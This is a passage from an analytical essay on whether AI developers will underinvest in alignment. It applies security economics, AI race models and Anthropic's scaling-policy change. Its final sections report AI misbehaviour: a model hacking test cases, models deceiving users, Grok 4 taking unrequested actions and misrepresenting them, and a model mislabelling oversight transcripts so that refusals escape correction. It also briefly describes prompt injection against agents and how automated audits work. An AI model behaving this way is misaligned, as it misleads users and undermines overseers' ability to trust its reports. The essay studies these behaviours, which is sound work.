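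The company also gains nothing by making a disaster smaller if the damage still exceeds the cap. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would save the public $3 trillion, but the company would be bankrupt either way. Gordon and Loeb's formula leaves out this effect because spending in their model lowers the chance of a loss, not its size.

### Where alignment departs from the model

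Gordon and Loeb's model has a single period, in which every decision and outcome happens at once. Krutilla and colleagues extended it to protection that lasts for years. They assumed that security systems lose between 10 and 33 percent of their value each year, and that firms discount future savings by between 3 and 20 percent a year. The best stock of protection was then two to six times as large as in the one-period model, and it prevented 59 to 84 percent of the expected loss instead of 37 percent. Its annual cost ranged from about a third less to slightly more than in the one-period model. If protection wears out completely in each period, their results match Gordon and Loeb's.

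Alignment work probably includes both lasting investments and recurring expenses. A training method that still works on later models is a lasting investment, while an audit of one model loses much of its value when the next model replaces it. The more work a developer has to repeat for every model, the better the one-period formula describes its costs.

Expected progress can also lower the best budget today. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model over several periods and finds that the best level of investment may fall when a new technology could change how defence works. A developer who shares Leike's hope for an automated alignment researcher might put off some work for the same reason. Waiting makes less sense if a failure in the meantime would be irreversible, and Krutilla and colleagues list irreversible damage among their model's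 omissions.

A firm using the formula also has to know how much it would lose in a breach. Gordon and Loeb assumed that this loss was fixed and finite and that the firm could estimate it. They stated that their model was not intended for catastrophic losses or for protecting national and public assets. No AI developer has a reliable estimate of how much harm a misaligned system might do, or how likely that harm is. Gordon and Loeb also held the threat constant, since a firm cannot choose how many criminals attack it. An AI developer partly chooses its threat when it decides how capable a system to train and where to let it act, so it can reduce the danger by waiting as well as by spending.

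Smooth diminishing returns may be the least safe assumption to carry over to AI alignment. Suppose an alignment method does nothing until it is complete, and then removes the whole risk. The firm in the running example expects to lose $256,000, and outsiders expect to lose the same. If the method costs $200,000, the firm buys it to avoid its own loss, and there is no shortfall even though half the harm falls on outsiders. If the method costs $300,000, the firm doesn't buy it, although it would prevent $512,000 of expected harm, and the shortfall is 100 percent. With such a method, a small change in its cost or in the firm's liability could matter far more than the smooth curves suggest.

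The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model is also risk-neutral, so it cares only about the average outcome. It would value a sure $50,000 the same as a coin toss between gaining $200,000 and losing $100,000. Gordon and Loeb considered this reasonable for most security decisions but unrealistic for immense losses, where people will usually pay more than the average loss to avoid the gamble. This risk aversion raises the best level of spending for society. It may do little to a developer's budget, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment, however bad the disaster is for everyone else.

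## The case that the security shortfall is small or unproven

Gordon and Loeb's formula yields a shortfall in almost every case where outsiders share the loss, because on a smooth curve one more dollar always removes a little more risk. In practice, a firm may run out of useful precautions, and outsiders may have ways to make it take their losses into account. Dourado (2012) makes both points in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* He defines a market failure as a trade that does not happen even though it would leave someone better off and nobody worse off. Nobody can observe a missing trade, so economists have to infer it. Dourado thinks writers on security infer one as soon as they notice an externality.

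### Externalities that leave no gap

Some harm is worth tolerating. If one person gains $10 from something that costs a neighbour $5, stopping it leaves them $5 worse off in total. In other cases, people have already paid for what looks to an observer like an unpaid externality. For 20 years economists cited bees as an example of market failure, because James Meade had argued in 1952 that beekeepers and apple growers benefit each other without payment. Steven Cheung talked to beekeepers and growers and found that growers routinely paid for pollination.

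Where bargaining is impractical, an owner can sometimes decide instead. Smokers and non-smokers in a bar can't hold an auction over smoking whenever someone walks in, but the bar's owner profits from choosing the smoking rule that customers value most. Dourado thinks an internet service provider does much the same when it decides whether to disconnect customers with infected computers. Disconnecting them leads to expensive help-desk calls, and the other customers may prefer a slightly slower network to a higher bill.

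Providers also put pressure on each other. Their security staff trade favours with their counterparts at other companies, and a provider that ignores complaints about its customers' machines can end up on a blacklist. Dourado took this evidence from interviews by Michel van Eeten and Johannes Bauer, though they had concluded that networks of hijacked computers were a market failure. He added that the victim may be able to prevent the harm most cheaply. When traffic from Russia overwhelmed a Georgian newspaper's website during the 2008 war, the paper moved to Blogger, which runs on Google's much larger network.

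The Mirai botnet got past both defences four years after Dourado wrote. The manufacturers of the cameras it infected are outside the providers' circle of contacts, and Dyn, one of the targets, was itself a large service that many websites shared.

Dourado's other main argument concerns inframarginal externalities, which are large in total but do not affect the decision a firm faces. Suppose an outage at a payment processor would cost the company $10 million and cost shops and their customers $40 million, and the chance of an outage is 10 percent a year. The company can halve that risk by updating its servers for $100,000. This reduces its expected losses by $500,000 a year, so it makes the update. The next available precaution is to rewrite its software for $5 million a year, which would lower the risk by one more percentage point. That would reduce the company's expected losses by $100,000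 a year and everyone's combined by $500,000. The company refuses, which is also the right choice for society because the rewrite would cost more than it saves. Outsiders still face $2 million of expected losses a year, but the company is not underinvesting in security.

The payment processor would have a security shortfall only if some precaution cost between $100,000 and $500,000 for each percentage point of risk it removed. As the external losses grow, that range widens, and a real precaution is more likely to fall inside it.

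Dourado observed that people who worried about the security of private infrastructure seldom named a worthwhile precaution that firms had failed to take. If firms did spend too little, he thought it was more likely because nobody, including regulators, knew what else was worth buying. He made an exception for utilities whose prices the government sets, since those rules can distort what they invest in. He would call any shortfall there a government failure rather than a market failure, but the utilities would still be spending too little.

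### The disasters that did not happen

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, asked why the catastrophes that security experts had predicted for decades had never happened. He answered that the society in which computers are used has plenty of other safeguards. A forged signature on a fax seldom does serious harm, because the same deal usually involves phone calls, meetings and bank transfers. Criminals also make mistakes, and make more when a large fraud requires accomplices to launder the money.

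Odlyzko went further in a 2019 essay called *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important*, which Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven’t destroyed America* (2019) excerpts at length. He concluded that accountants had been right to hold down security budgets, though security experts had long blamed them for it. Firms had left simple tools unused for decades without terrible results, while Hurricane Maria had done more damage to Puerto Rico than any cyberattack had done to a large population. He expects a "digital Pearl Harbor" eventually, but also more hurricanes and financial crashes, and money spent on one danger is not available for another. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he advised businesses to stick to ordinary measures such as backups and two-factor authentication, and to leave defense against hostile states to governments.

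This is good evidence against the claim that insecurity was about to wreck the economy. It is weaker evidence against underinvestment, because an accountant who turns down a security measure has usually counted only the firm's own losses. Total harm can also be low even when firms neglect cheap precautions. Odlyzko said in the interview that standard measures would have prevented most of the damaging attacks so far, and that companies which had lost large customer databases could now see they had been wrong not to invest.

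In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (2019), the security technologist Bruce Schneier accepted that the record had been tolerable but worried that it would not last once computers could act in the physical world. AI agents raise a similar doubt. The forged fax fails because different people handle the phone call, the meeting and the payment. If copies of one model handled all three, a single flaw could defeat every check.

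### When firms spend too much

Some economists argue that the private incentive to spend on security can be too strong. Suppose a criminal gang will rob one of two online retailers, taking $1 million, and will choose whichever has weaker defences. If neither buys extra protection, each has an even chance of being robbed and expects to lose $500,000. One can spend $200,000 on better defences and send the gang to its rival. The rival, now certain to lose $1 million, spends the same amount to catch up. Each again has an even chance of losing $1 million, and together they have spent $400,000 without preventing the robbery.

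A computer worm creates the opposite incentive because it spreads to any machine it can reach. Suppose the same $200,000 of protection would save the retailer that buys it $150,000 and would also save the other retailer $150,000 because the worm has one fewer place to spread from. Neither buys it, although each would be $100,000 better off if both did.

*Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security* (Shim, 2010) presents a formal model in which firms overinvest against targeted attacks, such as hacking a chosen company, and underinvest against untargeted ones, such as viruses. *The economics of cyber risk* (Abrardi, Comino and Grassini, 2025), a survey of the research, reports that Acemoglu and co-authors also found in 2016 that firms may overinvest to push attackers towards less protected rivals.

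Shim then examined surveys of Korean firms from 2007 and 2008. Firms that had suffered targeted attacks invested less in security than firms that had suffered untargeted ones. The surveys don't measure the best budget, so they can't show whether either group overspent. Low investment could also have led to the targeted attacks, rather than the reverse, if criminals pick firms that have invested little.

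The retailers' spending is pure waste only because the gang always robs someone. If better defences at both companies made robbery unprofitable, the gang might give up, and the spending would have done some good. How often attackers quit rather than move on to another target is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between kinds of crime.

Whether firms underinvest in security can also depend on their business model. Abrardi and colleagues describe a model by De Cornière and Taylor in which competing firms that charge their customers always provide too little security, because better security sharpens price competition. Firms funded by advertising provide too much, because security helps them stand out from their rivals.

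Alignment has this displacement effect only when a human attacker can choose among AI systems. A developer that stops its model from helping with fraud may send the fraudster to another company's model. The same may happen with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an AI agent that reads it. Attackers who can pick their victims will look for the agents that are easiest to fool, so a company may pay for protection that mainly moves the attacks to other companies' agents.

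A model that pursues the wrong goal of its own accord does not seek out the weakest developer, so correcting it does not make anyone else's model more dangerous. If the developer publishes the method, other models may become safer. If alignment work delayed a release, customers might leave for a less careful rival, which would shift some of the risk to that rival. But the careful developer would lose business, so it would have no motive to overspend. The best theoretical reason to expect too much spending therefore does not apply to alignment in this central sense.

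### What the loss figures measure

People who argue that firms underinvest in security have never had much data on the size of the gap. In *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025) describe the literature as "thinly developed" and made up mostly of anecdotes and examples. They quote Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, who complained that little research compares the risks a business has its own reasons to reduce with the risks society needs it to reduce. Healey and colleagues are less skeptical than Dourado, and they describe four kinds of market failure, including most of the forces in Anderson and Moore's account. But they want government economists to study each industry separately, and they allow that regulation may already have gone too far in some industries.

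Estimates of total losses are much easier to find. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. To measure what an attack costs a company, the Council searched news headlines from January 2000 to January 2017 and found 290 incidents at 186 firms. It then tracked each firm's share price from the day of the news until seven days later and subtracted the overall market movement.

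The firms lost an average of 0.8 percent of their value, or $498 million, per incident, but the median loss was only $15 million. The average fell to $338 million when the Council dropped the most extreme 1 percent of incidents at each end, which would be about six in all. A firm could therefore go through several ordinary incidents and learn little about its expected loss. Any argument based on a few quiet decades, including Odlyzko's, has the same problem.

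Share prices fell by only 0.56 percent after thefts of personal data. The Council took this as a sign that customers and employees bear most of the harm. That may be right, but share prices reflect shareholders' losses alone, so they would fall just as little if such thefts did little harm to anyone.

Other estimates vary widely. The Council cites one industry survey that put the average cost of an incident at $2.7 million and another that put it at $21 million, though the firms in the first may have been much smaller than those in the Council's own sample. Abrardi and colleagues report two estimates of the annual worldwide cost, one of more than $200 billion and another of $9 trillion for 2024, about 45 times as much.

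Even an accurate total of losses would not show whether firms spend too little on security, since some losses remain at the best budget. Schneier (2019) summarised a talk by the cybercrime researcher Richard Clayton, who concluded that people spend more on defence than they lose to the crimes. This does not show that they spend too much, because losses may be low as a result of the spending, just as a town with good flood walls may spend more on the walls than it loses to floods.

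Whether the typical firm spends too little on its own protection depends on how often expensive incidents occur. Abrardi and colleagues cite Italian surveys in which the median firm spent €4,530 on cybersecurity, an amount they consider inadequate. About one firm in four reported an attack in the previous five years, or roughly 5 percent a year if each had only one. The direct costs could reach €10,000, and in some cases exceeded €200,000. At 5 percent a year, a €10,000 incident costs an average of €500 annually, about a ninth of the median budget, while a €200,000 incident would cost €10,000, more than twice the budget. Losses to outsiders would be additional.

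### Whether more spending would have helped

A direct test would measure the harm that an extra dollar of security prevents. Simple comparisons between firms can mislead, because firms often raise their budgets after an attack. One study in Abrardi and colleagues' survey found that large American companies with a chief information officer were more likely to be hacked. These companies may just be better at noticing attacks and more willing to disclose them.

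Dourado relies on a 2000 estimate by Kevin Soo Hoo, who found that the last dollar firms spent on security earned them less than the last dollar they spent on other technology. If so, firms were overspending on security from their own point of view. But a firm's return excludes the benefits to its customers and other outsiders, and the estimate predates most of the attacks discussed in this debate.

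Changes in the law offer a better test, because a law can raise the cost of a breach for many firms at once. American states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. Romanosky and co-authors used the differences in timing to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 percent. Dourado had expected such laws to produce more security than customers wanted, since customers who cared could already choose a company that promised to notify them. The drop suggests that those private promises had left some preventable harm. But part of the drop may have come from people protecting themselves after a warning, and the estimate does not include what companies spent to comply. The estimate is evidence that worthwhile precautions existed, but not that firms' security budgets were far too small.

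Those who argue that security is underfunded can also now answer Dourado's request for examples. Mirai depended on default passwords that manufacturers could have changed cheaply. The 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread through computers whose owners had not installed updates that had been available for months. The Council cites an estimate that WannaCry alone cost the world economy billions of dollars. Updates can break other software and someone has to test them, so some of those owners may have had good reasons to wait, though it is hard to believe that all of them did.

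In 2021, ransomware disrupted Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the eastern United States, and led to emergency declarations in 17 states. Healey and colleagues use it as an example of a company whose weak security harmed people who were not its customers. The case shows that losses to outsiders can be large, but not that the company had passed up a precaution worth its cost.

Security economics gives a forecast about alignment better support for the direction of the spending gap than for its size. Firms neglect some precautions whose benefits to society exceed their cost, especially when the victims are strangers and protection at one firm also protects others. Nobody has shown that total security spending is half of what it should be, or even that it is too low once wasteful spending on defenses against targeted attacks is counted. The shortfalls of 52 and 84 percent in Gordon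 and Loeb's model came from assumed curves, so they are unsuitable as forecasts.

Dourado's point about ignorance applies more strongly to alignment than to security. A company that wants better security can buy tested products, while an AI developer may not know which alignment work would make its next model safer. But that ignorance may itself result from underinvestment, because research into what works also benefits rivals that did not pay for it.

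## The case that alignment will be underfunded, possibly worse than security

People who expect alignment to be underfunded usually start from the kind of harm an AI system can do. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a flaw costs ten million people $5 each, the diffuse harm totals $50 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $5. A delayed harm may appear only after the developer has replaced the model. A harm is hard to trace when one company trained the model, another built it into a product and a third gave that product access to its files, and none of them has published enough to establish who was at fault.

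Breaches of computer systems have all of these features too. A few AI models now run products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all of them at once. Bengio and colleagues add that separately developed models may share weaknesses, and that AI developers face the same pressure as software vendors to ship first. They conclude only that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to reduce such harms.

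*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the narrower and firmer claim that the neglect is in research on tail risks, meaning disasters that are unlikely but immense. It expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment in preventing many ordinary accidents, since a safer product is often a better one. Its evidence for the neglect includes a growing number of news stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those stories show that the companies were in a hurry, but not how much harm slower tests would have prevented.

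### When one developer's safety depends on another's

How much a company neglects a shared danger depends on how its efforts combine with everyone else's. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes three possibilities using city walls. If the builders all work on one wall, its strength may depend on their total effort. If each builds a different stretch, the enemy will come over the lowest one, so safety depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls, one behind another, safety depends only on the highest, which Varian calls the best shot.

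As an invented example, suppose a failure has a 60 percent chance of happening and would cost two AI developers $100 million each. Each step of safety work costs $10 million.

| Step | Fall in the chance of failure | Saving for one developer | Saving for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 points | $24 million | $48 million |
| Second | 14 points | $14 million | $28 million |
| Third | 8 points | $8 million | $16 million |
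| Fourth | 6 points | $6 million | $12 million |
| Fifth | 4 points | $4 million | $8 million |

With total effort, it makes no difference who pays for a step. The two developers together would do best to buy four steps, but they stop at two, because a third would cost either developer $10 million and save it only $8 million. Once one developer has paid for both steps, the other pays nothing, and Varian shows that if one has more at stake relative to its costs, it pays for everything. The best-shot case has the same outcome, except that anything the second developer spends is wasted.

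In the weakest-link case, each step costs $20 million because both developers have to take it, at $10 million each. Only two steps are worth buying, and each developer would choose two if it trusted the other to do the same. Identical firms therefore need not underspend. But if the second developer would lose only $60 million, it takes the first step, which saves it $14.4 million, and refuses the second, which would save it only $8.4 million. The first developer also stops there, because going further alone would achieve nothing. The second step would have saved the two developers a total of $22.4 million for $20 million.

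Adding firms makes the total-effort case worse. With four identical developers, even the fifth step is worth buying, because it saves the group $16 million, but they still buy only two. Varian's comparisons also include only the firms. If a failure would cost the public another $200 million, the identical developers in the weakest-link case should buy four steps but would still buy two.

Published alignment research is close to a best shot when one method solves a problem and everyone can copy it. Leike hopes an automated alignment researcher will work this way. Research is closer to total effort when progress comes from many partial results. Deployment looks more like the weakest link, because the least careful developer could release a model that harms everyone. The weakest-link comparison is imperfect, since a careful developer still prevents the accidents its own model would have caused,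 whatever its rivals do.

The order in which firms act also matters. When efforts add up, a firm that moves first can do very little and leave the rest to a rival that cares more. In the weakest-link case, a firm that moves first can safely take every step it expects the less concerned firm to match. This lets it raise the general standard, but only as far as the other firm would accept in its own interest.

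### Research that rivals get for free

If an alignment method cost $30 million to develop and saved each of three developers $20 million in expected losses, it would be worth $60 million to them together, but none would develop it alone. If one developer could keep the method secret and earn an extra $15 million by selling a safer product, it would do the research, because its $35 million gain would exceed the cost. Its two rivals would then miss out on $40 million of benefits. A company can therefore fund a lot of alignment research and still leave society with too little that anyone else can use.

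These spillovers do occur. Anthropic (2026) reports that after it built classifiers to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons, some other companies introduced similar ones, and it counts this as a success. These classifiers guard against misuse, not against a model with the wrong goals, but the benefit spreads in the same way.

That attitude makes more sense if a rival's disaster would also hurt Anthropic. In the invented example, suppose that each rival's use of the method would save the inventor another $6 million by making an industry-wide disaster less likely. The inventor would then gain $32 million from publishing, enough to pay for the research without any secrecy. The more a disaster at one developer would hurt the others, the smaller the shortfall in published research, provided that developers recognise the shared risk and do not expect someone else to do the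 work.

### Why more competitors can mean less safety

The threat of a shared catastrophe does much less to slow developers down when each wants to be first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. A catastrophe hits every firm, whichever one causes it.

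A developer with no rivals would collect the prize whenever it finished, so only impatience would make it hurry. With rivals, it could lose the whole prize by being slow, while much of the danger from its haste would fall on others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases total speed and the risk of catastrophe, because the firms spend a larger share of the pool on speed.

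A much simpler race with invented figures produces the same pattern. AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion. The chance of catastrophe equals the share of resources the winner spent on speed. A firm's chance of finishing in any given month is proportional to its spending on speed, and the industry would take ten years on average if every firm spent everything on speed. Firms discount the future by 10 percent a year, and each spends whatever share on speed is best for itself. In the table, the average value of AGI is measured at the moment someone reaches it.

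| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Average value of AGI to each firm | Chance of catastrophe with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | $55 billion | 14% |
| 2 | 24% | $13 billion | 22% |
| 3 | 25% | $0 | 25% |
| 6 | 26% | −$13 billion | 28% |

With six firms, each has a one in six chance of the prize but bears its full loss in any catastrophe. On average, each would be better off if nobody reached AGI, but they race anyway because a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), which suggests it may be why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions on development. If the six firms could agree on a common division of their resources, they would put only 7 percent into speed, even if they ignored losses to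 anyone outside the industry.

The break-even point in this simple race is three firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size. They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but reduces the risk of catastrophe only in markets below the critical size and increases it in larger ones.

The simple race suggests why. In a race between two firms, the firms on average want AGI to arrive. If they have plenty of resources, it will come soon anyway, so going faster saves little waiting and they can put a larger share into safety. In a race between six, the firms on average want to put AGI off. If resources are scarce, a firm can delay it a little by holding back. If resources are plentiful, its rivals will finish soon whatever it does, so holding back gains almost no time and the firm tries harder to win. A limit on computing power could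 therefore make a race between two firms more dangerous when it ends, though it would also end later.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) also describes a race that firms would enter at an expected loss, and concludes that the race stops only if firms have to bear the cost of ruin themselves. Making them bear it is hard when the loss could be many times what a company is worth.

The prize looks large enough to tempt companies into a race. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and notes that the leading developers must stay ahead of competitors to earn that back. Akshay Krishnaswamy, an executive at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can work out how to scale AI models safely. In the models of AI races, though, knowing how to build a safe system is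 not enough if building it takes longer. Their conclusion is much weaker if safety work also improves the product, as some economists and engineers believe.

### How much the race adds to the externality

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two causes of haste, the externality familiar from security economics and the contest for commercial leadership. Gan models three developers as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the developers race, this takes 18 months. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

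Gan then removes each cause in turn. On average, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk, though its share depends on which cause is removed first. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 percent. This is the best theoretical reason to think alignment might fare worse than security. Even a law that made each developer pay for all the danger it added would close only part of the gap, because every developer would still want to win.

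In Gan's model, the shortfall in safety investment is mostly a shortage of time. The racing developers put 5 percent of their computing power into safety. Raising that share to 25 percent at every company reduces the chance of catastrophe only to about 54 percent, because the companies keep racing. Slower development gives safety research more time to accumulate before the models become dangerous.

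Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose the research spending Gan had assumed. The results show what could explain a race that fast, so they are not evidence that companies are in one. If the period were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would produce the assumed spending.

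In another model, companies may release too late as well as too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers who can each release a system now or spend a period testing it privately. The first to release gains a larger share of the market, which can push both into releasing too early. But if the two systems are similar, each company can learn from its rival's release whether its own system is safe, so both may wait in the hope that the other will go first.

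As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the two companies in the model go from releasing it too early to releasing it too little. Once the danger is high enough, neither releases it, with or without competition. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent any further harm. A misaligned system that copied itself elsewhere or did permanent damage would violate that assumption, and alignment researchers worry about those failures most.

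They also show that an externality does not always lead a company to release too soon. Suppose a single developer would earn $1 billion from a system that gave its users another $3 billion of benefits. An accident would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $6 billion. The developer ignores three quarters of the benefits and three quarters of the harm, so it chooses the same release date as society would. If it paid for more of the harm without receiving more of the benefits, it might wait too long.

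Economists also disagree about whether more competitors make the problem worse. Polborn, one of the three economists behind the AGI race model, had earlier reached the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper, players push a dangerous activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which none may survive. Having two competitors creates the danger, but each additional one makes the group less reckless. A forecast that alignment will be underfunded requires only some competition, so this disagreement doesn't undermine it. A forecast that the problem will grow as more companies enter is much less secure.

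### A race in the laboratory

An experiment with volunteers can rerun a race under different rules, which is impossible with real companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who chose in each round between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more at once. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time would face a 30 percent risk.

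The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they detected no difference between maximums of 60 and 90 percent. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The results behind the paper's title came from a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Players copied each other's risk-taking. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on the effect of being ahead or behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, being ahead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates associated being ahead with slightly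 more Unsafe choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han kept the competition the same for everyone, so their experiment cannot show how much more careful people would have been without a rival. It also leaves out harm to outsiders, because the setback fell only on the player who took the risk. The experiment offers some support for the idea that one competitor's carelessness spreads to others. If companies behaved like these players, raising an already large penalty might do little to slow them, though a board of directors with months to decide may respond to penalties more than a volunteer does.

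### Anthropic's change of policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied each level of capability to the safeguards it would need. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause. Anthropic hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safety as a condition of release and set a standard that rivals would follow.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) partly worked. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the policy pushed its own staff to build better safeguards. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies now have such a framework. This fits Varian's account of a leader in a weakest-link problem, because Anthropic introduced the early safeguards alone at what it considered a reasonable cost, and others could follow without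 giving up much.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and divided the policy into two lists, one of what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now on the industry list.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors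 are blazing ahead".

Besides competition, Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation and a report by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security was "currently not possible". It had also found that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

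Critics accepted parts of this but still objected. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which makes future agreements harder and gives other companies an excuse to press ahead. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account because its employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, one critic wrote that a company that can change a commitment at any time has not committed to anything.

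Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the post, led the work on the new version. He replies that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments, but concedes that readers could easily have got a different impression. Williams and Freund confirm that the previous version had an escape clause in a footnote. They became less worried after closer study, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

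The case is good evidence that competition limits what a safety-minded developer will promise on its own. The company says so itself, although blaming rivals is also a convenient way to explain a decision with commercial benefits. The case is weaker evidence that one company's restraint is useless. Harris School of Public Policy's account of the AGI race model suggests that if one firm credibly commits to more safety, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less protection than a common rule would provide. An agreement among companies may not include such a rule. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

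The change also does not show that Anthropic cut its spending on alignment. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. It also began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals, which it hopes will protect work that can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Williams and Freund suggest that it could have gone further by committing to minimum staffing or investment for those goals. Without such a minimum, outsiders cannot tell whether the budget changed along with the promise.

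## The case that competition makes developers pay for alignment

Much alignment work gives a developer a better product to sell, whereas the race models assume that safety work slows a developer down and earns it nothing. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a habit of "hacking test cases". When asked for code that would pass a set of tests, it sometimes found a way to pass them without solving the problem. A programmer who discovers this has paid for code that doesn't work, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix it. Owners of cameras infected by Mirai had much less reason to complain, because the cameras were used to attack other people.

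Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has pushed AI companies to improve alignment. A company that wants to release models quickly needs quick ways to find and fix bad behaviour, so it has a reason to build better alignment tools. Rinehart borrows from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that people have to try things and correct their mistakes because nobody knows in advance which precautions will work. Wildavsky also thought that each correction makes the next one easier. The main evidence that this is happening with AI comes from automated audits of models released in 2025.

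### What the audits measured

Early in 2025, Leike was nervous enough about alignment to write an internal memo. Developers had begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and some of the resulting models deceived or lied to people. He says the memo "didn't age well" because later models behaved much better.

Anthropic runs automated audits with Petri, a free tool it released in October 2025. An auditor model plays the users and invents the tools and documents that the target model sees. If one approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge model scores each transcript from 0 to 1 on traits such as deception. In Anthropic's trial with 111 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 0.15 for overall misaligned behaviour, while GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 0.4.

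Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a larger test. Two auditors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each put every model through 181 scenarios. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored all the transcripts, producing 1,086 sets of scores per model. Newer models scored better than their predecessors on most traits. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored best, and rarely deceived users or helped them do harm. Leike adds that Google's models also improved during 2025.

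xAI's Grok 4 was the exception. It often did things nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the user asked. xAI sells to many of the same customers as the other developers, so competition does not guarantee that a company will fix even faults that users might notice.

The scores are better for comparing models than for measuring how safe any of them is, because they depend on how many scenarios invite a given kind of misbehaviour. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) tested Petri on small models and on copies altered to remove their safeguards. One of Petri's scores separated the originals from the altered copies almost perfectly, but the best commercial models differ much less from one another than those two groups do.

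The judges can also be unreliable. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds. When told that truthful labels would be used to discourage such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time. Reversing the consequence lowered the rate to 17 percent. A stricter definition reduced the 86 percent figure to 7 percent, but the model then often declined to give a label.

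Leike describes automated auditing as very imperfect but the best measure available. Anthropic uses it to guide its alignment work, so scores may improve faster than behaviour outside the tests. But he says that other tests and users' impressions also suggest improvement, so it is probably real.

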